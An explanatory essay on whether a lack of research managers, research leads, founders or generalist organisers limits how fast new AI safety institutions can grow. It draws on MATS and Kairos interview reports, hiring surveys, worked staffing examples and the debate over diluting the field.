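# Shortage of experienced research managers as a limit on new AI safety institutions

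## What research managers do, and why the question matters now

AI safety is research and policy work that aims to prevent advanced artificial intelligence from doing serious harm. People in the field work at small non-profits, university groups, government institutes and the companies that build AI models. Philanthropic funding is growing fast, but many of them doubt that new organisations could spend it well. They say the field has plenty of applicants but few people with the experience to lead a team, develop its junior members and decide what it should study. They usually describe this as a shortage of research managers.

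The term "research manager" is too broad. *What makes for good research managers, mentors, and leaders*, written by a practitioner, notes that 80,000 Hours, a careers-advice organisation, had named the shortage of experienced research managers as a bottleneck, and offers eight principles for doing the job well. These include making the purpose of the research plain to the team and meeting each researcher every week, mostly to listen. In many AI safety organisations, different people have these duties.

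Starting and running a research organisation involves four jobs. A research lead chooses what a team works on and supervises its science. This takes research taste, the ability to pick promising questions, scope them and drop poor ones without guidance. A research manager keeps projects and researchers on track through planning, feedback and coaching, and need not set the direction. An executive runs the organisation. Once it has thirty people or more, that means budgets, hiring and managing other managers, and the executive may do no research. A founder starts the organisation by finding the idea, the first money and the first colleagues. In a group of six, one person may do all four jobs. As the group grows, different people take on these jobs, and it can have plenty of people for one job but too few for another.

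### A week in the job

MATS, a large fellowship programme with offices in Berkeley and London, places new AI safety researchers under established mentors and employs research managers to support them. In *About my Job*, a senior research manager describes working there in 2025, mostly with fellows who had stayed on in London for the programme's extension. The manager met each fellow one-to-one for about 30 minutes a week. They discussed progress, well-being and results, looked for flaws in the next experiment, set goals and worked out what to ask the mentor. Follow-up took roughly another hour per fellow, unevenly spread, and included commenting on drafts, tidying notes for the mentor, helping with grant and job applications, and sorting out problems with computing access or expenses.

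At MATS, mentors provided most of the scientific guidance. Research managers handled other matters so that mentors could spend their time with fellows on research. ERA, which ran a fellowship on existential risk in 2023, also had mentors for subject expertise and research managers for project oversight and professional development.

At ninety minutes per fellow, direct research management does not fill a week. It took up less than half of the London manager's time, because the post had come to include managing other research managers, hiring, running events and finding office space. Promotion moved an experienced manager partly out of direct research management, and the number of fellows this manager supported halved.

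The experience requirements in job adverts are lower than the word "shortage" might suggest. MATS's *Research Manager* (2026) requires a bachelor's degree or equivalent and two to five years' experience across some mix of project management, people management, research, policy work and mentoring. Pay is $130,000 to $180,000 in Berkeley and £85,000 to £130,000 in London. Applicants can be strong in theory, engineering, management or communication. MATS's *Senior Research Manager* (2026) requires at least three years' experience in management and two in a technical industry. The senior manager starts by managing three or four research managers, and the whole sub-team looks after between 20 and 64 fellows.

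GovAI, an AI governance research organisation, recruits for a similar post on its three-month London fellowships. *Research Manager (Talent Development Team)* gives each manager about 15 fellows from a cohort of around 45, each of whom they meet weekly. At the London MATS manager's pace, those meetings would take more than 22 hours a week. The manager's other duties include selecting fellows, recruiting supervisors and running workshops. The supervisors are mainly responsible for feedback on the fellows' work. GovAI considers research experience a strong plus but does not require it.

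MATS staff disagree about how technical a research manager must be. The London manager, who had spent ten years as a technical product manager in financial services, found that deep understanding of a fellow's project was not always necessary, and that asking about priorities and uncertainties was often enough. In a recruitment post for MATS, Daniel Filan, Jeffrey Heninger and Avery Griffin argue that friendliness and support are not enough without a technical background, and say that research managers often have advanced degrees in computer science, physics or similar fields. The disagreement affects how many people could do the job, because if the London manager is right, the field can recruit from a very large pool of product and project managers.

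Filan also reports that fellows estimated, on average, that research management let them get 18% more done during the programme. With about six fellows per manager, each manager would add roughly one fellow's output (6 × 0.18 = 1.08). Filan calls the numbers plausible but not obvious. They are useful as a rough scale, but they deserve caution because they are fellows' own guesses about what would have happened without help, and they appear in a post meant to attract applicants.

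### Connectors, iterators and amplifiers

Much of the argument about who is scarce uses terms from MATS. In *Talent Needs of Technical AI Safety Teams* (2024), yams, Jones and colleagues drew on 31 anonymous interviews with researchers, leaders of organisations, funders and others to sort people in the field into three types. Connectors are conceptual thinkers who link theory to experiment and create new lines of research. Iterators are strong experimentalists who run tests quickly, usually on an existing research agenda. Amplifiers know enough to be useful as researchers but do their best work as communicators and as managers of people and projects, which increases what others produce.

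These are types of strength, and they do not correspond exactly to jobs. A research lead is usually a connector, or an iterator who has developed taste through years of experiments. The research manager is the clearest example of an amplifier, and MATS calls its own managers amplifiers. Executives of larger organisations are mostly amplifiers too, though some began as connectors and learned to manage. A founder's type depends on the kind of organisation. According to yams and colleagues, most small research groups grew around the vision of one connector, who started the organisation to have a team to pursue it. Training programmes and other field-building groups employ mainly amplifiers, and an amplifier could well start one. A young iterator does none of the four jobs and typically works under a research lead.

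An organisation's need for amplifiers changes with its size. Groups with fewer than ten staff told the MATS interviewers that they had little need for them, since money was tight and the founders could manage people themselves. The need became strong at around twenty staff. Several growing organisations were looking for an amplifier who also had research vision, but had noticed that few people had both vision and a willingness to compromise. They settled for willingness to compromise, because their existing leaders could supply the vision.

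The types also differ in where new people can come from. According to the 2024 report, amplifiers are in good supply in the wider labour market, and organisations often successfully hire ones with little background in AI safety. Even so, the interviewers found too few arriving to meet demand. Hiring connectors from outside is close to impossible, because people learn to reason well about AI safety mainly by doing a lot of it. If their account is right, better recruiting and good salaries should fix a shortage of research managers in the narrow sense, while a shortage of research leads would take years to fix.

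### What it means for one input to be the limit

Suppose a new institute has money for 60 researchers, 400 able applicants, and four people who can each lead a team of five. It can put only 20 researchers to work, because that is all its four leads can supervise. More money or more applicants would not change that number, but a fifth lead would raise it to 25.

Leads are therefore this institute's binding constraint, meaning the input whose increase would raise output most, given the current amounts of the others. This would stop being true at twelve leads. The institute could then supervise 60 researchers but would have no money left to hire more, so a thirteenth lead would have no team.

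Absorptive capacity describes the same situation from the donor's side. It is the amount of money an organisation or a field can spend in a period before the value of each further dollar falls sharply. If a researcher costs $200,000 a year, the institute has $12 million for researchers but can spend only $4 million of it well. Kairos, which runs AI safety talent programmes, wrote that the field's ability to find and train non-technical people was becoming the binding constraint on its growth, and especially on its capacity to "effectively absorb large amounts of funding".

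The institute could still use the other $8 million. It could expand its teams to seven or eight people and accept weaker supervision. It could hold the money until some of its junior staff were ready to lead, so its absorptive capacity over one year is a poor guide to its capacity over five. Or it could offer a team leader at an AI company enough pay to move. If that works, the shortage of leads is partly a shortage of money, and anyone who claims that money is no longer the limit has to explain why higher pay would not help.

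Research managers add to research capacity less directly than leads do. On Filan's figures, one more manager adds about one researcher's output, while one more lead makes room for five researchers. But managers can also increase the number of people each lead supervises. If handing over planning, notes and job references lets a lead take on seven people, four leads can supervise 28 instead of 20. How far this works in practice is an empirical question, and the answer determines whether managers in this narrow role can remedy the shortage of leads or are merely a useful extra.

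### The money from Anthropic's listing

The question became more pressing on 19 November 2026, when shares in Anthropic, which makes the Claude AI models, began trading on Nasdaq. Anthropic had sold 980 million shares at $83 each, a price that valued the company at about $1.5 trillion. Its seven co-founders have pledged to give away 80% of their equity, about $112 billion at the offer price. Canelakes (2026) notes in *'Voluntary, revocable'* that the company's filing describes the pledges as voluntary, revocable and not legally binding. The founders have not yet settled amounts, dates or recipients.

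Two other sources of money are separate from that pledge. Anthropic has put 5% of its shares, worth about $74 billion at the closing price on 23 November, into a Public Benefit Fund, but has announced no timetable for paying it out. Employees have also pledged shares, which the news site TechCrunch estimated to be worth about $23 billion, and the company matches those gifts at up to three to one. TechCrunch valued the fund, the staff pledges and the matches at $156 billion in total on the first day of trading. By the following Monday, a fall in the share price had reduced that total by $12 billion.

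Little of the wealth in Anthropic shares can move at once, because most holders face a lock-up, a contractual ban on selling, of up to 180 days. The co-founders' lock-up lasts up to 365 days from 18 November, though some of their shares come free about halfway through. MarketWatch's *The hidden catch in Anthropic's IPO* (2026) reports that directors, officers, consultants and present and former staff other than the founders could sell up to 315 million shares on the first day, and that further batches come free from mid-December. But many employees cannot sell or give away most of their holdings until spring 2027, as ABC News' *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* (2026) reports. Some will then put shares into donor-advised funds, charitable accounts with no yearly payout requirement, where the money may stay for a while. New institutions therefore have some months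 to prepare before the larger sums could reach them.

The money is not all for AI safety, either. Many of Anthropic's founders and staff have close ties to effective altruism, a movement that tries to direct giving to where it does the most good. AFP's *From Carnegie to Claude* (2026) lists both AI safety and global health among the movement's favoured causes. Animal welfare groups also hope for a share, and at least one co-founder is about to give to a savings programme for American children. Established donors also spread their money across causes. In July, Coefficient Giving, a philanthropic funder that supports AI safety among other causes, raised its commitment to GiveWell, a grantmaker in global health, to $1 billion, according to AsiaOne's *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* (2026).

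Even a small share of the founders' pledge would be a lot of money for a field as small as AI safety. One per cent is about $1.1 billion, enough to pay some 5,600 researchers $200,000 each for a year. In teams of five, they would need about 1,120 leads. Kumar Garg, whose organisation Renaissance Philanthropy matches donors with scientific projects, told the Associated Press that "deploying philanthropic capital is hard".

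People disagree about what the field needs more of to turn such sums into good safety work. MATS, which trains junior researchers and interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders in late 2025, thinks it is senior people who can supervise. On this view, the imaginary institute has its four leads and cannot find a fifth. Kairos' *AI safety's biggest talent gap isn't researchers*, published in April 2026 to announce a residency run with the research centre Constellation, argues that the scarce people are generalists who found or run organisations, or run programmes and operations, and that without them there may be no institute at all. Others think that money is still short, or that too few grantmakers are available to find good projects and recommend them to donors, so the budget for 60 never arrives. Some believe that the missing leads are already among the 400 applicants and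 that organisations fail to hire them. *New talent is coming to AI safety* explores this possibility through 25 interviews, 18 of them with experienced professionals trying to get into the field.

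## The view that senior supervision is the tightest limit

MATS set out the fullest version of this view after its interviews in late 2025. It writes that even where an organisation has money, "each senior researcher can only mentor a limited number of juniors before quality degrades". A junior who has not yet developed research taste needs help to choose a question, judge the results and decide when to drop a project, and giving that help takes time from the senior researcher's own research.

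Organisations respond by hiring very selectively. They cannot spare the time to train people, so they look for researchers who can set an agenda, work on their own and contribute straight away. This makes sense for an organisation that is short of supervision but not of money. Suppose an independent researcher costs $200,000 a year, takes one hour of the lead's week and produces one unit of work, while a junior costs $100,000, takes three hours and produces 0.6 units. The junior produces more per dollar (six units per million dollars against five), but the independent researcher produces five times as much per hour of the lead's time (1 unit against 0.2).

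A hire who turns out to need close supervision also takes up hours that the lead had meant for others. Employers therefore rely most on having worked with a candidate themselves, or on a reference from someone whose judgement they know. According to MATS, they learn more from these than from credentials, interviews or even publications. They have little use for ordinary academic references, because professors seem to describe all their students as brilliant.

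An able junior without such a reference is stuck, because employers want proof of independence and the usual way to become independent is to work under someone senior. Fellowships offer a way in, but MATS heard that three months is often too short to tell a truly independent researcher from one who does well only under close supervision. Juniors who get no further never gain the experience to become senior, so a few years later the field has fewer supervisors than it could have had. Organisations also have a weak incentive to train juniors, because training takes up their lead's time now and a competitor may later hire the trained researcher.

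Some of the remedies that employers suggested to MATS would make it easier to identify juniors who need little supervision. One is a standard evaluation of each fellow by their mentor, covering taste, speed, communication and independence. Another is a four-week work trial, which would let organisations screen four or five times as many candidates but would produce less research. These remedies would not give leads more time to supervise the other juniors.

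In *Building & Scaling the AI Safety Research Community*, an interview on The Cognitive Revolution podcast from around the start of 2026, MATS co-executive director Ryan Kidd said that once a fast-growing organisation reaches a certain size, the main question about an applicant becomes "is this person good enough to warrant the extra management overhead?" Such an organisation also needs people who can quickly become managers or research leads themselves. Hiring managers tell MATS that they have the money and a clear need, but that applicants do not meet their bar.

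MATS does not say how many juniors one senior researcher can take on, and the argument depends heavily on that number. Many of the people it interviewed in 2024 wanted roughly 50 more iterators and ten amplifiers to manage them, a ratio of five to one. Kidd reports much larger teams at the AI companies, with 10 to 20 people per manager at OpenAI and, Kidd believes, 18 under one manager in Anthropic's alignment science group. With 18 researchers per lead, the imaginary institute's four leads could supervise 72, but it has money for only 60, so money would be its limit. Kidd mentions these teams as a sign of strain, and their members may have needed little supervision to begin with. Reporting to a manager also doesn't guarantee close scientific guidance. Still, the figures are some evidence that quality declines gradually as teams grow, and that organisations in a hurry accept some of that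 decline.

### What MATS heard in 2024 and 2025

John Teichman conducted and analysed all 23 of MATS's 2025 interviews and wrote the report. The interviewees were mostly team leads, programme leads, founders and hiring managers. They worked at funders, think tanks, AI companies, non-profits, for-profit safety firms and government bodies. MATS chose these organisations from its own knowledge of the field. Most of the interviews were about technical work, so the findings on governance rest on fewer people. MATS calls the report "a synthesis of interview impressions, not a quantitative study". MATS does not say how many interviewees named supervision as their main problem, or how many mentioned it without prompting.

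The 31 interviews of early 2024 began as a check on a similar claim. People in the field kept telling MATS that a lack of research leadership was the main thing holding AI safety back. The team's early work suggested that this was true mostly of mid-sized organisations that wanted more leadership capacity, and that even there people skills often mattered more than high-level research insight. In the finished report, organisations with 10 to 30 staff wanted amplifiers most, ahead of iterators. Safety teams at the large AI companies put iterators first and amplifiers second, while organisations with fewer than ten staff wanted iterators and machine learning engineers.

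In the late 2025 report, the central shortage was of senior researchers who can supervise, although technical organisations still strongly preferred iterators and demand for amplifiers was growing, especially in governance. This differs from the 2024 report, where the most pressing shortage of management was in growing organisations of a certain size and good managers from outside the field could often fill it. Outsiders could much less easily fill the 2025 shortage of scientific supervisors, which affected technical organisations in general. The reports had different interviewers and gave no counts, so it is hard to know whether the field changed or MATS spoke to different people. When a reader asked how well the 2024 report had held up, MATS replied that it had not formally checked, though the three types still seemed sound.

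Organisations short of supervisors may still ask mainly for iterators. An iterator with good taste needs little supervision, so hiring one may be a way around the shortage. Each manager also supervises several researchers, so an organisation might want 50 iterators and only ten amplifiers, yet be held back by the lack of amplifiers. But an organisation with plenty of supervisors and many experiments to run would also ask mainly for iterators, so a list of desired hires does not show which situation an employer is in.

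MATS also reports that some larger, well-established organisations clearly had the capacity to take on more people, but internal headcount rules stopped them. These organisations are an exception to MATS's account, because another supervisor would not have helped them grow. MATS does not say how many there were or how many people they employ, which matters because a few big employers could account for a large share of the posts open to juniors.

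### Why research managers are hard to find

*The most overlooked roles in AI safety*, a short post from 80,000 Hours in January 2026, is about research managers in the narrower sense. It calls research management a substantial bottleneck and gives two reasons the jobs are hard to fill. Few candidates have the required mix of some knowledge of AI safety research, people skills and management experience, and people who care about AI safety generally want to do research themselves rather than manage other people's.

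In an interview with the podcast Into AI Safety, Kidd says the closest equivalent to an amplifier in the technology industry is a technical programme manager, who may write little code but has to understand how engineers work. Most of MATS's own research managers have some academic research experience, and others come from data science, consulting or technology start-ups. Kidd knows of no good training route for such people, whereas would-be founders now have several programmes. Status is also a problem, because the field gives researchers the most credit, and members of MATS's operations team have seen people look disappointed on hearing what they do. Research managers do a more technical job than operations staff, but they also work mainly to improve other people's research, so they may well get some of the same reaction.

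If able people avoid the job because they would rather do research, the field lacks willing managers more than capable ones, and better pay, more recognition or a clear path to promotion might bring in more of them within a year or two. 80,000 Hours also says that a great research manager often doesn't need to be a great researcher, and that project managers, people managers and executive coaches can do the job well. The London manager at MATS agrees. This weakens the claim that research managers are the field's tightest limit, because employers could then find many of them in other industries.

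In its January post, 80,000 Hours says the field also lacks executives who have managed and grown teams of 30 or more, founders, field-builders, communicators, mid-career professionals and people willing to take support roles. These shortages cannot all be the binding constraint, and 80,000 Hours does not rank them.

### How much of the evidence is independent

Many posts agree that this shortage exists, but several of them trace back to one organisation, MATS. 80,000 Hours wrote its January post after a conversation with Kidd, though it adds that Kidd's views matched what it was hearing from other leaders. When Kidd told Into AI Safety that amplifiers are the dominant hiring need at organisations of 10 to 30 staff, Kidd was relying on MATS's 2024 interviews, which were by then about 18 months old.

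*Talent Constraints in AI Safety*, a review from May 2026, concludes that the field has strong routes for young researchers but too few senior ones to mentor them, and that research managers seem particularly hard to find. The review draws on every post and document its author could find from roughly the previous three years on hiring needs and training routes, except those that seemed unreliable or out of date, and on conversations with several people in the field. For the shortage of mentors, it relies mainly on Teichman's report. It treats research managers as one kind of senior researcher who could mentor juniors. This blurs the difference between the people who guide the science and the people who keep projects on track, and makes two separate shortages look like one.

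The reviewer acknowledges relying heavily on Kidd and MATS for every section except the one on grantmaking, which relied on staff at Coefficient Giving. The reviewer had been in the field for only four months and asked more experienced people, including Kidd, for comments. The review also lists information that nobody seems to have published, including a reliable count of the people working full-time on AI safety in 2026 and good data on the supply of leaders. Without a count of junior and senior staff, nobody can calculate the field's supervision ratio or tell whether it is getting worse.

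MATS has an interest in the result. It runs fellowships and employs research managers, and its 2025 report describes fellowships as crucial to hiring and ends with an appeal for donations. A finding that employers need trusted references and longer observation of candidates favours organisations that supply both. But the finding that employers cannot absorb existing juniors could work against MATS, because donors might reasonably ask why they should pay to train more. MATS is therefore less likely to have shaped the result to suit itself, although it could still have heard most from employers who share its views.

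BlueDot, which runs introductory courses on AI safety, spoke to more than ten hiring managers in technical research, policy and communications. *We asked 10+ AI safety orgs about their hiring needs* reports that their main difficulty was finding people who care deeply about AI risk and can lead work independently, or "hit the ground running". This agrees with MATS on how selectively organisations hire, but does not show that they do so because supervisors are scarce. BlueDot's explanation is that the organisations, most of which have fewer than 50 staff, cannot match the salaries of big technology companies and so look for people with other motives. BlueDot has its own interest here, since it recommends its free course as the first step for newcomers.

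Surveys reported by 80,000 Hours give a more mixed picture. Barnes (2025), in *What 38 AI Safety Hiring Managers Told Us They're Looking For*, reports answers from 38 people running organisations in the field. The hardest people to find were good chiefs of staff, people with policy experience, Mandarin speakers, and European citizens who know about AI; research managers are not on the list. In July 2026, 80,000 Hours' *Scaling organisations making AI go well* cited two surveys, one its own and one by a grantmaker, in which organisations struggled most to fill senior management and operations posts, including chief operating officers, chiefs of staff, directors of operations, and senior programme or people managers. This is good evidence of a shortage of managers, but most of these jobs involve running an organisation, and only the senior programme or people managers come close to supervising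 researchers.

### When a hard-to-fill job limits the field

Nearly all of this evidence is about which jobs are hard to fill, but a job can be very hard to fill without being the field's binding constraint. The Mandarin speakers in Barnes's survey are an example. An institute might search for a year for a researcher who speaks Mandarin and understands AI policy while the rest of its work went on much as before, whereas a missing research lead might keep five funded posts empty. A survey that covered only which people were hardest to find would not show this difference.

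A job may also be hard to fill because the employer offers too little or asks for too much. If an organisation wants a research manager with a doctorate in computer science, ten years of management and a long record in AI safety, its difficulty hiring may reflect those requirements more than a shortage of managers in the field. Kidd told The Cognitive Revolution that finding a great people manager with research experience means hitting two bullseyes at once, and that Google avoids this by giving research management and people management to different staff. Other employers could also split the job and hire a person for each part.

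The best evidence would come from comparing organisations that gain a research lead with similar ones that gain only money. If supervision is the tightest limit, the first group should soon take on several more juniors without a fall in the quality of their work, and the second should grow much less. Organisations could also report how much money for junior posts went unspent in a year because nobody could supervise the new staff. For research managers in the narrow sense, a fellowship could assign managers to only some of its mentors, then compare how many fellows each mentor could take and what those fellows produced. Neither of MATS's interview studies attempted such a comparison, and the closest available evidence is the MATS fellows' own guess that research management raised their output by 18%.

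On Into AI Safety, Kidd called mentorship the main bottleneck in the field, but also said that 275 people had applied to be mentors for the summer programme and that MATS had to reject about 80% of them. At least 100 of those rejected, and perhaps 150, met MATS's own standard, and Kidd has passed such names on to other programmes for the past two or three years. So many capable people are willing to mentor a fellow for a few months, and the limit on fellowships may instead be money, office space, research managers or suitable fellows. The May 2026 review supports this, noting that many fellowships accept fewer people than they have room for.

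These figures are weaker evidence against the claim about permanent jobs. Mentoring a fellow for a summer, with a research manager handling much of the rest, takes far less time than being responsible for an employee for years. Many of the mentors already have full-time research jobs, which they would have to leave to lead a team at a new institute. Still, the figures suggest that some of the missing supervision is available from people who could each give a few hours a week. An institute that could combine their time might need fewer full-time leads.

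In *80,000 Hours says we need more people*, Nick (2026), a job-seeker, asked why organisations with money and hundreds of strong applicants do not create more posts. Conor Barnes, who manages the 80,000 Hours job board, answered that organisations may lack the management capacity to absorb more people, and that scaling up is harder than it looks. Nick replied that, if so, more money should go into middle managers, onboarding and training, and pointed to the technology companies that hired aggressively during the COVID-19 pandemic and trained people who were not a perfect fit.

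The challenge is fair, because organisations usually spend money on whatever is holding them back. MATS is doing so by advertising for research managers. Where other organisations are slow to spend, leaders may be too busy to hire the people who would relieve them, or may fear that a poor manager would do more harm than an empty post. They may also have less money than outsiders suppose, or may not think that management is their main problem. Salary offers over time would help separate these explanations. If organisations had plenty of money and were desperate for supervisors, pay for research leads and managers should be rising faster than pay for other staff.

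The interviews are also a limited guide to what new institutions need, because MATS and the others mostly asked people at existing organisations. They know which posts they cannot fill, but they are poorly placed to say how many useful organisations nobody has started. A reader of the 2024 report compared this approach to asking a company how many chief executives it wants. The MATS team replied that it had deliberately said little about the people needed to found new organisations.

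## The view that founders and organisers are scarcer

Ryan Kidd published *AI safety undervalues founders* in November 2025, at about the time of MATS's second round of interviews. Kidd (2025) argues that the field gives people who start and build organisations too little status, pay and support compared with researchers and prolific writers. As a result, he argues, would-be founders do research instead or leave the field, fewer organisations start, and researchers whom those organisations could have employed have nowhere to work.

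Kidd reports that applications to mentor at MATS were rising 1.5-fold a year, and applications from would-be fellows faster still, while the amount of research talent deployed rose only 1.25-fold a year. (The EA Forum version of the post gives 2.2 for mentors and 1.8 for fellows, with the same 1.25 for deployment.) Kidd asks what it would take for the field to grow between tenfold and a hundredfold in eight years. At 1.25-fold a year it would grow about sixfold. Tenfold growth would require 1.33-fold a year, and hundredfold growth 1.78-fold.

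This gap between applications and deployment could result from a shortage of founders, supervisors, money or suitable applicants, and the figures don't show which. Kidd describes the post as "hot takes with less substantiation than I'd like", says it was written with ChatGPT, and discloses a conflict of interest as a founder of such an organisation. Kidd has also named different limits at different times. In the post, Kidd calls training programmes and founders the primary constraints. Kidd added grantmakers in a comment on the EA Forum, and called mentorship the main bottleneck on the Into AI Safety podcast.

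### Why able people might avoid leading

According to Kidd, research jobs tend to bring more status, better pay and easier access to good offices and advisers. Many of the field's successful founders, such as Beth Barnes and Buck Shlegeris, have research-heavy roles, so newcomers who admire them may copy the research rather than the founding. People who worry about AI catastrophe are also often sceptical, cautious and drawn to theory, and Kidd thinks such people are less likely to court investors or launch products. Grantmakers have sometimes deliberately held back the growth of young organisations, which gives founders less reason to expect support for ambitious plans.

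The May 2026 review *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* agrees about the incentives. In a company or a political party, people compete for the top job because it brings money, visibility and power. In AI safety, someone who could be a technical researcher often gains little by leading an organisation instead, and takes on more risk and responsibility. People in operations do earn more if they become leaders, but the field's training programmes select mostly for research ability and so produce few operations people. Even organisers of university AI safety groups, who have some practice at running things, mostly want to become researchers, partly because technical jobs usually pay better.

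One commenter on Kidd's post disagreed that founders lack status, and thought that founding an organisation already carried quite a lot of it, at least once the organisation seemed to be doing well. If that is right, the hard part is the first year or two, when a founder has given up a research job and has no results yet. Seed money and a guaranteed salary would then do more to encourage people to become founders than podcast interviews with existing ones, which are among Kidd's suggestions.

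The reviewer found no solid evidence that founders are scarce, and weak incentives do not prove that they are. Every post on the subject relied on anecdote or reasoning from vague information. The reviewer did not know how many AI safety organisations start each year, but guessed that the number was in the low tens and that perhaps only a few had much effect. No incubator seemed to have published anything about a lack of promising founders. MATS reports that 10% of its alumni from before 2025 have founded an AI safety organisation, which is a high rate for a programme that trains researchers.

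The reviewer still suspects that the field could use more founders and leaders, and has heard of a few organisations that spent a long time searching for a leader. Such a shortage may be hard to see from outside. When a director leaves and nobody suitable applies, a researcher may take over out of duty. The organisation then has no vacancy to report, but it has one fewer researcher and a manager who is reluctant to do the job. The reviewer also suggests that there may be enough potential founders but too little support for them. Incubators and funders want evidence of credibility, which people usually get through a research career, so those who would make good founders but mediocre researchers may never apply.

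### The case for generalists

In Kairos and Constellation's April 2026 post, Topaz and colleagues write that generalists are the binding constraint. They count founders and heads of organisations as generalists, along with programme managers, people managers, recruiters, chiefs of staff and grantmakers. A research manager at MATS would probably also fit this definition, so part of the disagreement with MATS is about what to call the people who are in short supply.

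By their count, more than 20 research fellowships will train between 2,000 and 2,500 people in 2026, while about seven programmes for non-research work will train around 300. That is roughly seven or eight research fellows for each non-research fellow. They also estimate a similar ratio in the field's current workforce, with a few thousand people in AI safety research and a few hundred in non-research jobs. The imbalance in training therefore does not by itself show a shortage, since it would roughly preserve the field's current mix of jobs.

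Topaz and colleagues need to show that the field has the wrong mix of people, and they give some reasons to think it does. They believe that the field has more good technical and policy ideas ready to use than people who can put them into practice, and that extra researchers now add less than they once did, especially outside the top 10%. They also think it plausible that AI will automate safety research sooner than most other kinds of work. The 300 fellows are spread over many roles, and Topaz and colleagues estimate that the existing routes into field-building, such as running fellowships and recruiting, lead to only five to ten hires a year.

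The authors base these claims on two years of running talent programmes, their own hiring, and conversations with about 30 senior leaders over six months. They do not say how many of the leaders agreed. They were also promoting a residency for generalists, which they announced in the same post. Kairos, which had three staff in January 2026, has since raised $50 million and advertised ten roles. It therefore has direct experience of trying to hire such people and a strong interest in persuading more of them to enter the field.

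Topaz and colleagues accept that the wider economy has many good managers and administrators who could do "hard ops", such as finance, law and human resources, where an experienced professional usually needs no background in AI safety. They say "soft ops", such as designing a fellowship or managing its participants, is different because it requires noticing which opportunities are valuable, and someone who does not know the field or care about its aims would miss them.

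Several people interviewed for *AI safety is maturing*, another study of generalist roles, disagreed. They thought a capable senior professional could learn enough about AI safety for most of these jobs in weeks, while professional judgement and outside contacts take years or even decades to build. The May 2026 reviewer agrees with Kairos that there are almost no pools of experienced field-builders outside the AI safety community. When one reader questioned this, the reviewer conceded that such people exist but said they were hard to find, partly because their job titles rarely mention field-building. Another reader still found the claim astounding and pointed to the environmental, labour and religious movements, which have employed organisers for generations.

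A few weeks may be enough to learn to run a programme, as some people think, but not to choose which programme to run. An experienced trade union organiser could probably manage a fellowship's admissions, housing and events within a month or two. Deciding whether the fellowship should train policy advisers or interpretability researchers, who study the inner workings of AI models, takes more knowledge of the field, but a colleague could supply it. The number of qualified applicants for non-research roles, which Kairos reports is often only 0 to 5 per advert, therefore depends partly on how much knowledge of the field employers demand from each person.

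### How an operator, a manager and a founder each add supervision

A research lead who works 40 hours a week might spend 20 of them on hiring and finance and another five on reading and planning the research. That leaves 15 hours for supervision, enough for five junior researchers at three hours each.

A head of operations joins and takes over 16 of the 20 hours, leaving the lead only the final interviews and the main budget decisions. The lead now has 31 hours for supervision, enough for ten juniors, which is five more than before. If the group had instead hired a research manager to take over planning and coaching, the lead would have spent two hours per junior rather than three, and the original 15 hours would have been enough for seven juniors, two more than before.

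The order reverses if the lead spends little time on administration. With only five hours of it a week, the lead has 30 hours for supervision, enough for ten juniors. An operator who takes over four of those five hours lets the lead take on one more junior, while a research manager lets the group take on five more. A small group whose founder does everything will therefore usually gain more from an operator, while a group with good administrative support will gain more from a research manager.

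These numbers slightly overstate the benefit of both hires. A lead with enough hours for ten juniors may still be unable to think properly about ten projects, and ten juniors create more hiring and finance work than five. But the example shows why MATS and Kairos can both be right. The group is short of supervision, as MATS says, and the cheapest way to get more of it may be to hire the operator who Kairos says is missing. The May 2026 review makes a similar point about heads of operations and chiefs of staff: an organisation may be unable to grow until it fills such a post, and may then be able to hire several more researchers.

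A founder adds supervision by creating posts for research leads, but whether the field as a whole gains depends on where the leads come from. If a founder opens an institute with four leads who already ran teams of five elsewhere, there is no net gain, because their old teams lose their supervision. If the four were working alone, in universities, or in companies where they led nobody, the field gains room for 20 juniors. MATS turns away capable mentors, which suggests that some such people exist, though Kidd's figures do not show how many would leave their present jobs.

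### The dispute over dilution

Kidd wants the field to grow faster, but many people in AI safety have long been wary of that. An influential 2022 memo argued against building a mass movement because it would dilute the field's quality. Kidd admits to not really understanding this worry. If weaker candidates arrive, fellowships and funders can keep their standards high, forums can moderate more strictly, and as a last resort funders can slow growth again. Meanwhile, the leading AI companies have been doubling or tripling in size each year.

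Oliver Habryka, who runs Lightcone Infrastructure, the organisation behind the discussion site LessWrong, replied that filters do not work this way. People who want to get in learn what the selectors look for and imitate it, and those turned away may resent the field and press it to lower its standards. Every signal of quality then becomes less reliable, including for good candidates. He compared this to the market for used cars, in which buyers who cannot tell a sound car from a defective one become wary of them all. He also thought the AI companies' rapid growth had been bad for the world, and so was a poor model to follow.

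Kidd answered that MATS had raised its bar with every programme for four years and felt little pressure from rejected applicants. Its acceptance rate fell from 33% in summer 2022 to 4.3% in summer 2025 for applicants, and from 100% to 27% for would-be mentors. This astonished Habryka, who had thought it obvious that the typical fellow had been getting worse, and who claimed that by the end of a programme half the fellows could not explain why AI might be an existential risk. Habryka added that a falling acceptance rate proved nothing, because the problem was a flood of applicants who had learned to look good.

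Habryka is right about the acceptance rate, which would fall whether the extra applicants were strong or weak. Kidd's other measures are better. Mentors' ratings, job placements and scores on a coding test had all risen, although Kidd had no charts ready. Kidd rejected the claim about half the fellows but agreed that mentors increasingly wanted people who could run machine learning experiments, and cared less about their views on strategy. Someone who attended both the fourth and the eighth programmes thought quality had fallen slightly. The later group had fewer outstanding people but fewer very weak ones, and although some seemed never to have thought about existential risk, most were very concerned about it.

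So the fellows may have become better at experiments while fewer of them had a considered view of what the field should do. An iterator with a good lead can manage without such a view, but a future lead or founder will find that much harder. Habryka made this point too, noting that large employers press programmes like MATS to produce staff for existing teams, even if what the field lacks is executives.

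Growth can also backfire more directly. Another commenter spent much of 2018 to 2020 helping recruit people to AI safety through workshops. The participant most clearly affected arrived uninterested in the subject, left persuaded, and a few months later went to OpenAI to work on making AI more capable. The commenter still guessed that the workshops had done more good than harm. But a recruiter has little control over what recruits do next, and the same is true of a founder whose organisation trains hundreds of people.

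### How well founders need to know the field

Habryka agrees with Kidd that many more people should start organisations, but they disagree about which people. An ordinary start-up with a bad product loses customers and has to change or close, whereas a safety organisation can please its funders for years without reducing any risk. Habryka therefore thinks the leaders of a safety organisation need to understand the problem well enough to judge for themselves whether the work is useful, and that they should either show this understanding by publishing their thinking or spend a long time working under someone who has. Habryka expects that young people encouraged to found something in "AI safety" will mostly end up selling AI companies simulated tasks for training their models, which has little to do with safety.

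Kidd replied that founders should work hard on their ideas but need not publish research or write on forums, though founders of research organisations should often lead papers. Kidd knew of only two companies from the AI safety community that were of the kind Habryka feared, compared with about 150 organisations that promote safety. Habryka pointed out that selling training tasks had only recently become very profitable, and offered to bet that many more such companies would appear within a year or two.

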